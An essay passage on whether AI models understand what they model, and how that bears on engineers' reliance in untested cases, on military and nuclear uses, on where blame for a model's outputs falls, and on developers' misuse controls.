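|---|---|---|
| The model understands the subject | Engineers can try it on unfamiliar problems, with checks. Developers need misuse controls | The model may lack some essential measurement. Developers need few controls until someone can supply it |
| The model does not understand the subject | Engineers should use it only in conditions like those they tested. Developers need misuse controls | Engineers should leave it alone. Developers need no special controls |

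Whether a useful model also understands matters to an engineer, because no one can test every case and the engineer has to guess how the model will behave in the untested ones. A user could have relied on the transformer in the orbit study for positions in similar solar systems, but would have had no warning that it would get forces wrong. A model that had learned the law of gravity and used it consistently would have been safer for the question about forces.

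This is also one reason to be stricter about autonomous weapons. Battles regularly produce situations that nobody tested. Amodei mentions the judgement of trained soldiers, by which he means roughly the ability to handle such situations. A model with a low error rate on a test range might still lack that ability.

Understanding also affects responsibility. An engineer who passes a difficult judgement to a colleague who understands the subject has usually acted reasonably, but one who applies a printed table outside its range has been careless. Likewise, relying on a model for a difficult judgement would usually be reasonable if it understands the subject, but careless if it works like a table and the problem is outside its range. It is harder to say whether the model itself could share the blame. That depends partly on whether it understands in the conscious sense, since people seldom blame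 something that has no awareness of what it does. As long as there is no good reason to think that models have such awareness, the people who built, chose and approved them carry all the responsibility. Even if a model were fully conscious, a chief engineer who approved a design it produced without checking it would still be at fault.

Lin thinks decisions about using nuclear weapons call for wisdom, compassion and mercy as well as competence, and he doubts that people who feel no horror at nuclear war should be making them. If he is right, a system that experiences nothing would be unsuitable for these decisions, however accurate its answers were, but engineering calculations such as the load on a bolt don't require the ability to feel horror.

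Misuse controls depend on how useful a model would be to someone seeking to cause harm. When Anthropic introduced stronger protections with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it defined the relevant danger as a model's ability to "significantly assist" people with basic scientific training in obtaining, producing or using weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic did not ask whether the model understood the weapons. Governments have likewise restricted weapons manuals for decades because of what a reader could do with them.

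Knowing whether a model understands weapons engineering can help a developer guess which controls the model will need. A model that only repeats known solutions is unlikely to help with a request unlike anything in its training text, while one that understands the subject might help with requests that no tester thought of. But the developer would still have to test how much the model helps, because even one that understands the subject may add little for someone who already has a good textbook.
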